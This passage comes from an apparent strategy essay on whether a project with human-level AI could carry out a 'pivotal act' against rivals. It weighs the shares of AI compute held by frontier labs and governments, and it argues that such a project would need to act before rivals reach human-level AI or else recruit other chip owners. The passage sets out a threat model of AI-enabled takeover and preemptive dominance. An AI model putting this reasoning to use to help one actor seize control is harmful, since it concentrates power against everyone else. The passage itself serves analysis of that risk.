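A project attempting a pivotal act can't count on outnumbering its opponents, because its rivals' copies would be trying to stop it. If AI can't exceed human-level intelligence, both sides' copies think equally well, so the side with more chips usually has the advantage. Dean expects the largest two or three AI companies to have 15–20% of the world's AI computing power each by the end of 2027. A company with 20% would be outnumbered four to one if everyone else joined forces against it. Companies like these don't yet use most of the world's AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so a government that felt threatened could take over many chips that now do other work.

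For a time after the first project reached human-level AI, its rivals would have plenty of chips but no equally capable AI to run on them. The project could run more copies by renting some of those chips, but its rivals are unlikely to rent them out once they realize what is happening. To use its numbers against them, the project would have to act before they had human-level AI too, or persuade enough other chip owners to join it.
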